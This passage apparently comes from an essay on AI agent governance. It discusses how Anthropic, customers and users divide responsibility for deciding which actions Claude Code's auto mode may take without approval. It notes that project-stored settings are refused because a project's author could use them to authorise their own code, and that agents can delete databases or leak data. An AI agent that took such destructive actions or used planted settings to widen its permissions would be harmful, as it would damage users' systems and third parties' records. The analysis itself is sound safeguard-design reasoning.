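Developers, users and users' employers can divide the work according to what each knows. Users and their employers know which data and systems matter to them. The developer sees failures across many customers, so it can better estimate how often a type of action goes wrong. Auto mode partly follows this division. Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting an action and deciding whether the user authorised it, and customers describe their own systems and add rules. Claude Code doesn't accept these descriptions from settings stored inside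 a project, because someone else may have written the project and could use them to permit their own code to run.

Developers also have an interest in the answer, because a company that sells an agent benefits when people use it for longer but doesn't pay for most of the databases it deletes. Anthropic says that auto mode's users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes for review. If a developer counted only its own losses, H would be close to zero for many actions. Customers can more easily check whether a developer is doing this if it publishes its estimates of likelihood and harm and lets outsiders examine the evidence. The developer might have to keep some details private because attackers would learn from them.

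People who never use the agent have no say in defaults based on what users approve. Someone else has to count their losses, much as road agencies can count harm to pedestrians by basing speed limits on injuries as well as on how fast people drive. An employer has some reason to protect its customers' records, since it may have to compensate them for a leak. A hobbyist who builds a website for a local club may not have the money to compensate anyone, and may not know the risk exists. The agent's developer has to provide the protection for such users, but anyone who writes their own list of hard denials in Claude Code can still leave out the rule against leaking data.
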